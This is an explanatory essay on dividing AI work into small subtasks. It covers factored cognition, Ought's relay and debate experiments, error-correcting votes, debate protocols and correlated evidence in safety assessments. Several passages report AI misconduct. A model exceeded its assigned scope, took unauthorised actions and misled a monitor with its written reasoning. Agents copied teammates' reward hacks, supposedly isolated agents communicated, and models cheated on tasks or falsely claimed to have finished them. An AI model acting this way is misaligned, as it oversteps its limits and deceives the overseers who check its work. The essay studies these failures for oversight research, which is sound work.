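Fixed interfaces limit the range of things a group can do, but the group can still do things that none of its members could do alone. The four financial agents could work in a fixed order and still produce a report that none of them could write, though they couldn't switch to an unrelated task such as designing drugs. The content that passes through an interface also matters, because a paragraph leaves much more room for unintended signals than a single number does. The loan summaries in the MONA experiments had a fixed role and a monitor, and one model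 still learned to signal nationality through their tone.

The interfaces also have to stay fixed in practice. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated.

Agents can pick up bad habits as well as skills from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Under the proposal, the person who passes work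 between agents could prevent much of this by keeping the agents' outputs separate, but could also cause it, for instance by pasting one agent's flawed extraction into the next agent's instructions as an example.

In their patchwork argument, Tomašev and colleagues assumed that the individual AIs would be fairly weak. When they wrote, most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The strongest can now finish about a week's work, so an office that splits up a project may well be giving small assignments to many copies of one general model. Those copies don't need to pool their skills to become general, so the larger worry is that they might coordinate.

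People can misuse the split too, since pieces of work that each look harmless can serve a harmful whole.

### What a subtask limit needs besides an instruction

Stating the scope explicitly helps, but the effect fades. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40 per cent of the time if three of its own turns came after the reminder. This favours short subtasks, because the instruction is still recent when the work ends.

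An agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. Anthropic replayed the research model's run, adding an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When replayed from a later point, after it had spent a long time considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. In the pesticide office, the equivalent would be letting the model answer "no dose reported" and accepting that as a proper result.

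Unlike those two measures, permissions don't rely on the model's cooperation. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. The prompts in those tests described a restriction that didn't exist, so someone has to check that the limits are real. But some tasks need wide access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

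Monitoring matters more where an AI needs wide access, but the model's account of what it is doing can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A monitor should probably judge a model's actions before it reads the model's explanation.

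The developer still mostly determines the model's tendencies. Anthropic now trains models on some deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because its employees found the model more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake. Customers can't see such decisions, so independent tests like Gray Swan's are one of the few ways to compare models before giving them even small tasks.

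## Can hard problems be cut into parts that are solved separately?

Short, separate subtasks make it easier to keep an AI within its assignment, but an office can use them only if the problem can be divided. Splitting 400 pesticide studies into 400 extractions is easy. It is much less clear that the final judgement about the pesticide, or a long proof, could be split in the same way. The factored cognition hypothesis is that even these problems can be divided, if workers keep breaking the pieces down until each is small enough for one person or machine. The pieces must also be strictly self-contained. A worker should be able to finish one part of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem or even knowing that it is about physics, whereas in ordinary teamwork everyone knows what the team is trying to do.

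Ought (2018) described how this could work. Each worker gets one question, a separate workspace, and perhaps 15 minutes. The worker can take notes, write an answer, or ask subquestions, and each subquestion goes to a different worker. If something is too long for a message, such as a book, workers get a link that they can open piece by piece. The time limit is partly for safety, since no worker has long enough to build up knowledge or plans that don't appear in the written record.

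In principle, a tree of workers like this can run any program a computer can, because each worker can carry out one instruction. The hard part is finding the right way to split a problem, and the tree fails only when workers limited to short sessions can't find it.

### Training a model on assembled answers

Much of the interest in factored cognition came from a training method called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too big for a person to demonstrate or judge, such as designing a city's transit system.

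Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better. A person splits it into subquestions about cost, usefulness and possible problems, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers into a verdict. At the start the model answers at random, so the person does all the work. Developers then train the model to give the person's verdict directly from the original question. In the next round the improved model answers subquestions better, so the person's verdicts improve, and the model learns to match those. After many rounds, if all goes well, the model's answers approximate those of an enormous team of people who each did a small part.

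The method relies on a weaker assumption about decomposition than the full hypothesis does. Splitting a problem only has to produce a slightly better answer than one copy of the model would give alone, even if it wastes a lot of effort, because training accumulates the small gains. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to do in parallel. An office following the proposal needs decomposition to work better than this, because it has to act on the combined answer straight away.

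Iterated amplification uses human integration to teach a model, while the proposal would keep a person integrating the results of every task. Choosing between transit designs, for example, involves value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. There is no separate score for a good answer, so the model has to learn what one is from how the person combines the answers to the parts. To save labour, developers soon train a second model to take over the splitting and combining by imitating the person, and this second model generates the training data. The finished model answers whole questions, possibly in a completely different way from the person.

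Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the model has to work out where a given item ends up after many shuffles. The model can find the item's position after 40 shuffles by finding where it is after 20, then where 20 more would take it. The models learned nearly as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the problems, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But that procedure was a hand-written program, not a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments couldn't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

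Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran an early test on natural material in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They cut books into passages by a fixed rule, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries until there was one for the whole book. People could judge the model's work without reading the book, which made feedback more than 50 times cheaper to collect. About 5 per cent of the final summaries matched the quality of human ones, but the model's summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. A weaker version's summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentioned a woman called Laura who had advanced breast cancer, without explaining why she mattered to the book. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so the technique is mostly of historical interest, but anyone who summarises one chapter on its own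 still has to guess which details will matter later in the book.

### A relay of programmers

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested factored cognition on people. It recruited 103 programmers to work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

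The players started 40 problems and solved four, working for 48 hours in total over 288 turns. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the 20 to 90 minutes that Ought estimated one of its players would need working alone. However, the time was unevenly spread. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five players, and many of the others may just have run out of volunteers.

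The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress, but a bug in a single line of code was still there when the program reached the last player, and it probably kept them from solving the problem. Finding a bug usually requires understanding both the problem and the program, and the program had become too big to understand in the ten minutes each player had.

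One player later recalled receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read them. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job. On one problem, that job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. Some groups started labelling their notes so that later players knew what to skip, and spent whole turns tidying up. This probably helped, but it took time that a solo programmer would not have needed.

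Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working. It hadn't run a rigorous comparison with people working alone. It thought players might do better with practice at splitting problems and coordinating, and that the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software might also have hurt their performance.

The relay also differs from the proposal, in which the integrator has no ten-minute limit and can keep the whole problem in mind for months. Nobody in the relay could do that, which may be the main reason it went badly. If so, the result supports having an integrator who knows the whole problem, whether a person or an AI.

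### Judges who saw one step of an argument

In 2020 Ought studied a closely related question, whether people can check an argument if each of them sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using a few subclaims and short quotations that supported each subclaim. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who saw only one step then estimated how likely it was to be valid. Some judged a subclaim from its quotations, and others judged whether the main claim would follow if all the subclaims were true.

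This structure had a depth of two. At depth one, the quotations supported the main claim directly, and at depth zero, judges saw the claim with no evidence. At least four people judged each step. If their combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the whole argument failed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. At depth two, the procedure accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, for a precision of 0.91. But it accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims, a recall of 0.42. It was right about 34 of the 49 claims, an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.51 for calling every claim false.

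These figures are probably optimistic, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, picking those that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent. The rule it chose for depth two accepted a step roughly when every judge gave it more than a 23 per cent chance of being valid. If Ought had used the median judge's estimate and a threshold of 75 per cent, precision would have been 0.60, recall 0.25 and accuracy 0.55. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes to the rule changed the results a lot. The study also couldn't show whether depth two was better than depth one.

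Ought then looked at another setting, in which judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases, the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but the details that made this clear were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. A judge who had read the whole review would probably not have been fooled.

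The same setting rejected 12 true claims. For six of them, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous, as when a reviewer spends two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde but never uses the word. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12, so better quality control would have helped, though it would help less when evidence is convincing only as a whole.

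A person who checks the pesticide extractions one at a time is in the same position as these judges and can't see that evidence on children is missing. The integrator can do better by looking at everything together, but 400 studies are much more to read than an Ebert review, which is about a page long.

### The arithmetic of chains

Recall was low partly because one weak step was enough to fail an argument. Arguments at depth two had 4.2 steps on average. If judges wrongly failed 19 per cent of valid steps, and did so independently, an argument with that many valid steps would pass only about 41 per cent of the time, which is close to the recall Ought measured.

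The same calculation applies to any task in which every step has to be right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is $p^n$. With 100 steps and 99 per cent accuracy on each step, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

| Number of steps | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step | 99.99% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
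| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Splitting a task into small steps lets a checker examine each result before anyone builds on it, which can greatly improve the chance of success. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of error. If a checker finds and repairs 90 per cent of the errors before the next step starts, the error rate falls to 1 in 1,000, and the chance that all 100 steps succeed rises from about 37 to 90 per cent.

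Correlated errors, which tend to occur together because they share a cause, can undo most of this gain. If the checker is another copy of the model that did the work, it may misunderstand a table in the same way. Suppose it shares the worker's misunderstanding in half of the cases where the worker is wrong, and repairs 90 per cent of the remaining errors. The error rate is then 0.55 per cent, and the chance of complete success is about 58 per cent. If the checker shares every misunderstanding, the chance falls back to 37 per cent, even though every step is recorded as checked.

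Errors can also be correlated between steps. If a single misreading of the instructions would spoil all 100 steps, the errors are concentrated in fewer attempts, and more attempts are perfect. In the extreme case, 99 per cent of attempts succeed completely and 1 per cent are wrong throughout. An office might prefer this, or it might find one thoroughly wrong assessment worse than several with small mistakes.

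In many tasks, an error also does less damage than it would in a chain of steps. An average over 400 studies will hardly change if the AI misreads three of them slightly, whereas one invalid step can ruin a proof. Before relying on this arithmetic, an office has to know whether a few errors would barely change its result or could make it useless.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme use of small subtasks and error correction. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. The leading models of 2025 could usually write out a whole solution for five or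 six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model received a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer's position to the next call.

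The system also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Answers of more than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Once its reasoning went wrong, the model tended to repeat itself.

For subtasks of one step each, Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance of finishing without any errors as

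$$P=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

where $p$ is the chance that one answer is right, $k$ is the lead in votes that an answer needs to win, and $s$ is the number of steps. The formula assumes that votes are independent and that all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. It also requires $p$ to be more than a half. If each answer is right 99 per cent of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a 34 per cent chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps, and a lead of four gives about 99 per cent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step than shorter ones.

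This depends on keeping the subtasks small. If each call had to produce a series of moves before the vote, correct series would still match each other, but they would become rarer as the series got longer. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each subtask, so voting on single moves is much cheaper than voting on whole solutions.

The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake, though one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The votes weren't perfectly independent, since the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when a program repaired badly formatted answers. Discarding the badly formatted answers instead reduced shared errors but had little effect on the average error rate. A more varied set of steps might have included one that the model usually got wrong, and more votes on that step would have made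 the wrong answer more likely to win.

The result is an impressive demonstration of reliability, but it provides little evidence about whether hard problems can be split, because the way to split this puzzle was already known. Every call received the strategy, and the current position contains all the relevant information about earlier moves. A short program can solve the whole puzzle. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, which let them measure error rates and choose the number of votes before the full run.

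Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is coming up with a plan, from execution, which is following one, and they tested execution. They report promising early results from a system that finds its own way to split up the multiplication of large numbers, but they leave open whether some important problems can't be split at all. They also argue that tiny subtasks could make AI safer, since each agent would know little about the wider task, have less chance to collude with others, and could be a small model. That argument applies only to problems that can be split. Voting also works best on questions with one right answer, so agreement among ten copies of a model on how much harm to bees is acceptable would be little reason to accept that amount.

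### The dispute over splitting problems in general

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people can't split problems in general. He thought this was obvious, because anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly groups divide up intellectual work. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He had expected the relay to fail.

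One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects the contract to be worse than one written by an owner who is also a legal expert, because so much is lost when the two explain things to each other. For centuries, businesses have had strong reasons to solve this problem, but he thinks they still have no good general solution.

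Wentworth accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some kinds of work very well, but he objects to relying on decomposition for everything. People who plan to solve a large problem this way have to split each of its subproblems too, and a single one they can't split may be enough to make the plan fail.

An engineer in the same discussion described why technical teams are hard to break up further. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only if they constantly explain things to one another, until they all understand much of the same material. The best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, or to notice that the customer's requirements weren't what everyone thought. The engineer expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth as much time on it.

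The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that evidence from human institutions might not transfer to groups of AI systems. Employees have their own interests, and economic theories of why organisations are inefficient depend heavily on the resulting conflicts. Copies of one model, all trained to answer the question, might not have such conflicts. Organisations also have to limit how many coordinators they employ because people are expensive, whereas an AI system could add as many copies as it needed.

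Wentworth answered that the schemes under discussion mostly use models that imitate people, and that good intentions don't prevent bad outcomes. A worker deep in the tree might ignore its question and send an urgent warning to the top instead. If the warning is persuasive, other workers will pass it on, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, messages may reach the top because they are good at getting passed on. Wentworth had also worked at startups where about 20 people broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He pointed out that most organisations don't spend the largest part of their budgets on coordinators, which suggests that adding more soon stops helping. But he gave Dai's point some weight, since particularly good coordinators are extremely expensive.

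Dai was also sceptical of these schemes overall, but thought Wentworth hadn't explained why shared goals and almost unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough. Another participant, who had correctly predicted that the relay would struggle, argued that AI systems could use far more elaborate procedures than companies do, because a company has to teach a procedure to every employee, while a developer can train one model and use it in every position. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if the schemes depended so much on such procedures, researchers should prioritise testing those procedures on people.

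Dai seems right that bad experiences in companies can't settle what AI systems could do. But his reply supports the proposal less than it supports factored cognition, because under the proposal a person integrates the results. Even an office that runs 400 copies of a model can't copy the official who has to understand how the results fit together. Adding human coordinators brings back the coordination problems Wentworth described.

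The proposal can still work even if Wentworth is right about problems in general, because an office doesn't have to split everything. It can give AI the parts that separate cleanly and leave the rest to the integrator, who is free to spend weeks on it. But if the rest is most of the difficult work, the office gets little from AI where it most needs help, and will be tempted to hand over the whole problem. Agents that can finish about a week of software work without anyone splitting it first strengthen that temptation.

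### Which tasks split well

A task is easy to split if someone knows how to divide it before the work starts, each worker needs only a short description, a checker can judge each result without knowing the rest, and a fixed rule joins the results. Extracting doses from 400 studies meets all of these conditions, as does solving the Towers of Hanoi once someone supplies the strategy.

Ought also listed arithmetic and rough numerical estimates as favourable cases. A group can estimate an unfamiliar quantity by finding upper and lower bounds for its components and combining them, and each worker needs to know about only one component. Ought expected much more trouble with problems that people solve with concepts learned over a long time. A question from the middle of a mathematics textbook may be easy for someone who has worked through the first half. Strangers with 15 minutes each would first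 have to write down what that reader had learned, which the reader might not be able to explain.

Checking whether a politician's statement is true can be difficult for the same reason. People often change their minds a little with each piece of evidence, using rules of thumb they would struggle to explain. A group would have to write down all of these small changes and rules before anyone could combine them.

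Problems such as debugging, or weighing rat trials against surveys of farm workers, are hard to split because their parts depend on one another. Even if the separate findings are correct, they may rest on the same mistaken assumption, which no single subtask would reveal.

Many tasks fall in between, because the right split becomes clear only after the work has begun. An official might ask for toxicity data, notice that the worst results all come from one formulation of the pesticide, and realise that the useful question is which formulation farmers buy. The proposal works better here than a fixed list of subtasks, since the integrator can stop and ask for something else. But the integrator has to notice that the question was wrong, because an AI asked only to extract the data has no reason to point that out.

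The tasks that are easiest to split into parts have the least need for a person to integrate the results. A program joined the million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, and nobody had to judge how they fitted together. Human judgement is most useful when the parts depend on one another, but giving AI only separate parts works worst on those tasks.

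## How can sound parts add up to a wrong whole?

When the parts of a problem depend on one another, someone can combine correct results and still reach a wrong conclusion. Suppose the AI has read all 400 pesticide studies without a mistake. The official could still miss a danger that nobody asked about, count the same evidence several times, or overlook how separate findings combine.

Pesticides break down in soil into products that can also be harmful. If the official asked only for data on the pesticide itself, the results will omit a breakdown product that reaches drinking water, even if they are all accurate. To catch that omission, someone has to think about where the chemical goes after a farmer sprays it.

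Overlapping evidence causes a different problem. Suppose 30 studies found almost no residue in food, but the same laboratory tested all their samples, and none of the studies checked its method. If that method misses most of the residue, all 30 are wrong, and an official who counts them as separate confirmations will be far too confident.

Findings can also interact. Suppose residues of a pesticide on apples, grapes, wheat and lettuce each give a small child 30 per cent of the safe daily dose. Four studies, one for each crop, can correctly report exposure well within the limit, while a child who eats all four gets 120 per cent. A program can do that addition once somebody asks for it. If every study looked at one product at a time, it would be much harder to discover that a common fungicide stops bees from breaking down the pesticide.

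### Correct research and a false assessment

The same problems could affect AI safety research. Developers hope AI agents will do a growing share of the work of checking and aligning the next generation of models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong conclusions even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

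The end product of such research is an "overall safety assessment", an estimate based on all the evidence of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The assessment can be wrong because a single piece of research contains an error that nobody notices (an output-level failure), or because every piece is correct as far as it goes but someone combines them wrongly (an aggregation-level failure).

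Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage in which work is divided much as the proposal suggests. Agents write code and run experiments, while people choose the research directions and assemble the assessment. But even a well-defined experiment involves judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what the model did. Whoever combines the results needs to know about these decisions, because two experiments that rest on the same questionable choice don't confirm each other.

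Suppose agents have written ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is safe. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, they may all fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues see three sources of such correlation:

- The agents share weights, training data and training methods.
- The human reviewers share biases.
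- The research shares assumptions, methods and concepts.

Some of these links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are not, and a group of papers can depend on one another even if every pair is independent.

Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and their papers are likely to be more correlated than papers by different people. Eventually, some of their arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

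Bowkis and colleagues argue this but didn't run an experiment to measure how often reviewers miss such errors or how often assessments combine evidence badly. They cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 per cent of samples. But the developers caught those cases, so the figures are better evidence that agents make errors than that people overlook them.

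Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. A developer who releases a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment might not get a chance to correct the error. The pesticide official is in a better position because the regulator can withdraw a product, but some harms take decades to appear.

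An agent could pick out the few most important papers so that a person has less to combine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the assessment then depends on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

A calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose the official initially thinks a pesticide is equally likely to be safe or harmful to people. Ten studies then test it. Each has a 0.8 probability of passing the pesticide if it is safe and a 0.4 probability if it is harmful. All ten pass it.

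If the studies are independent, the chance that the product is harmful is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{10 passes})=\frac{0.4^{10}}{0.4^{10}+0.8^{10}}=\frac{1}{1+2^{10}}\approx 0.1\%$$

Now suppose that all ten were done on rats, and that they assume rats process the chemical in the same way as people. There is a 10 per cent chance that this is false, in which case each study passes the product with probability 0.8 whether or not it harms people. A harmful product can now pass all ten studies in two ways, by luck or because the assumption is false:

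$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{10 passes})=\frac{0.9\times0.4^{10}+0.1\times0.8^{10}}{0.9\times0.4^{10}+0.1\times0.8^{10}+0.8^{10}}\approx 9\%$$

The risk is about 90 times what the official would calculate by treating the studies as independent. Checking the ten studies one by one wouldn't help, because each could be a good study of rats. More studies of the same kind would barely help.

| Number of studies, all passing | Chance of harm if independent | Chance of harm with the shared assumption |
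|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

Different evidence helps much more. If five of the ten studies relied on a separate assumption that also had a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance of harm would fall to about 1.6 per cent. If the official instead kept all ten rat studies but tested their shared assumption and reduced the chance that it was false to 1 per cent, the chance of harm would be about 1.1 per cent.

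Ten passes in a row are more likely if the studies can't detect harm, so they raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10 to about 18 per cent. An official who didn't know about the assumption would find the passes reassuring.

These numbers are invented. A real official would have no exact figure for the chance that the assumption is false, and might not even realise that the studies share it. Combining the evidence well therefore takes skill both in finding what the studies have in common and in then doing the arithmetic.

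According to Bowkis and colleagues, scalable oversight methods don't yet help much with this. Most of them break a question into subquestions and assume that the answers are easy to combine, as in a logical deduction. But in a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another in complicated ways.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Checking an argument piece by piece can fail even when the argument is purely logical. In AI debate, a scalable oversight method proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One breaks its case into subclaims, and the other chooses a subclaim to attack. They repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. For example, a dispute about whether a large program works might be reduced to which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look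 up.

This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with people in both roles, and found that dishonest debaters could often keep their opponents from finding the flaw. The dishonest debaters used obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a few bad steps that neither side can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that any given step has a small chance of being flawed.

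A simple example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick mathematical test shows that it has smaller factors, without showing what they are. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number X and claiming, separately, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one claim must be false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one to attack would be able to find the factors, and nobody is known to be able to do that.

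A judge might learn to distrust that trick, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater then defends that subclaim in the same way, and keeps repeating the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many false things that almost any answer follows from them.

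Random checks help even less than they would with the 400 extractions, since a judge who checks 50 of 1,000 steps has a 95 per cent chance of missing a single flaw. Rejecting all long arguments wouldn't work well either, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 statements before it was half finished. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater.

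Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. The same limit applies to a person who integrates an AI's work, even if nobody is trying to deceive them. Ought's judges each saw one step of an argument about a film review, but the argument had few enough steps that together they could check them all.

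### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of debate in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other AI, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true.

The prover then picks a subclaim where it thinks the estimator's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next topic, and the prover splits it in turn. In each round, the protocol checks whether the estimator's new probabilities fit the one it gave before. If they don't, the prover gains points for predicting the direction of the error, and it loses points for a wrong prediction. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly. Later rounds are worth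 more, so an honest prover that finally exposes a false estimate can recover all the points it lost earlier.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, and exactly one is false, but neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains very little. The estimator needs only to be reasonably uncertain, whereas the opponent in the older form of debate had to find the false subclaim.

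The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. Let $V$ be the prover's total score, $d$ the depth of the argument, and $\rho$ a measure, explained below, of how easily small errors can overturn it. An honest prover can get at least

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ge\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

on almost every question, whatever the estimator does. For any prover at all, there is an estimator that holds its average score to

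$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. A prover that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time can therefore earn little more than 60 per cent of what an honest one can secure. Training that rewards the score should favour the truth. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few subclaims.

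The guarantee for honest provers requires that the prover know the right answer to every subclaim and that the argument be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion must change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof with 100 steps that all have to be right has a $\rho$ of 100. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, so at a depth of $d = 3$ the drug claim would need around 64 debates and the proof around a million.

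Without stability, the protocol is still safe in that the estimator can defeat false arguments, but it will also reject true answers supported only by fragile arguments. Barnes, who helped identify the original problem, replied to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's plain-language account of the method. She was impressed by the mathematics but thought it didn't solve her original examples, because rejecting every suspicious argument had always been possible and the difficulty was accepting the good ones.

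An early version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

The protocol doesn't solve the problem of the ten studies. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports a claim, but they ask whether a judge who receives three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. The protocol also needs a correct rule for getting from the subclaims to the conclusion. If the rule is that a pesticide is safe when most studies pass it, and nobody has made the assumption about rats a subclaim, the estimator never assigns that assumption a probability. The estimator can represent correlations between the subclaims it receives, but the proof's bound on its computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 512 for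 three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Irving also helped write the 2026 argument that existing methods can't recombine correlated judgements satisfactorily.

There is little practical evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both roles on questions about long reading passages, with other AI models in place of the human judge. The debates failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou think scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But they used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that sometimes didn't give a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about what stronger models could learn.

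### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers faced this problem long before AI. When the United States was building the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. According to NASA's *Introduction to system safety* (2013), each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of their own component. This left problems where the components met, and system safety developed as a separate discipline in response.

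Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues that reliable components don't make a safe system. Accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between components that are all doing what their designers specified. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) summarises her 2004 study of five spacecraft losses and failures, including NASA's loss of the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999.

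When the lander's legs unfolded during its descent, the movement made their sensors briefly signal a touchdown, which was normal for the legs. The software was supposed to shut down the engines when the sensors signalled a landing, and its requirements didn't mention the false signals. The engines probably stopped about 40 metres above the surface, and the lander fell the rest of the way. Because the legs and the software had both worked as specified, testing either one more thoroughly against its own specification would not have prevented the crash.

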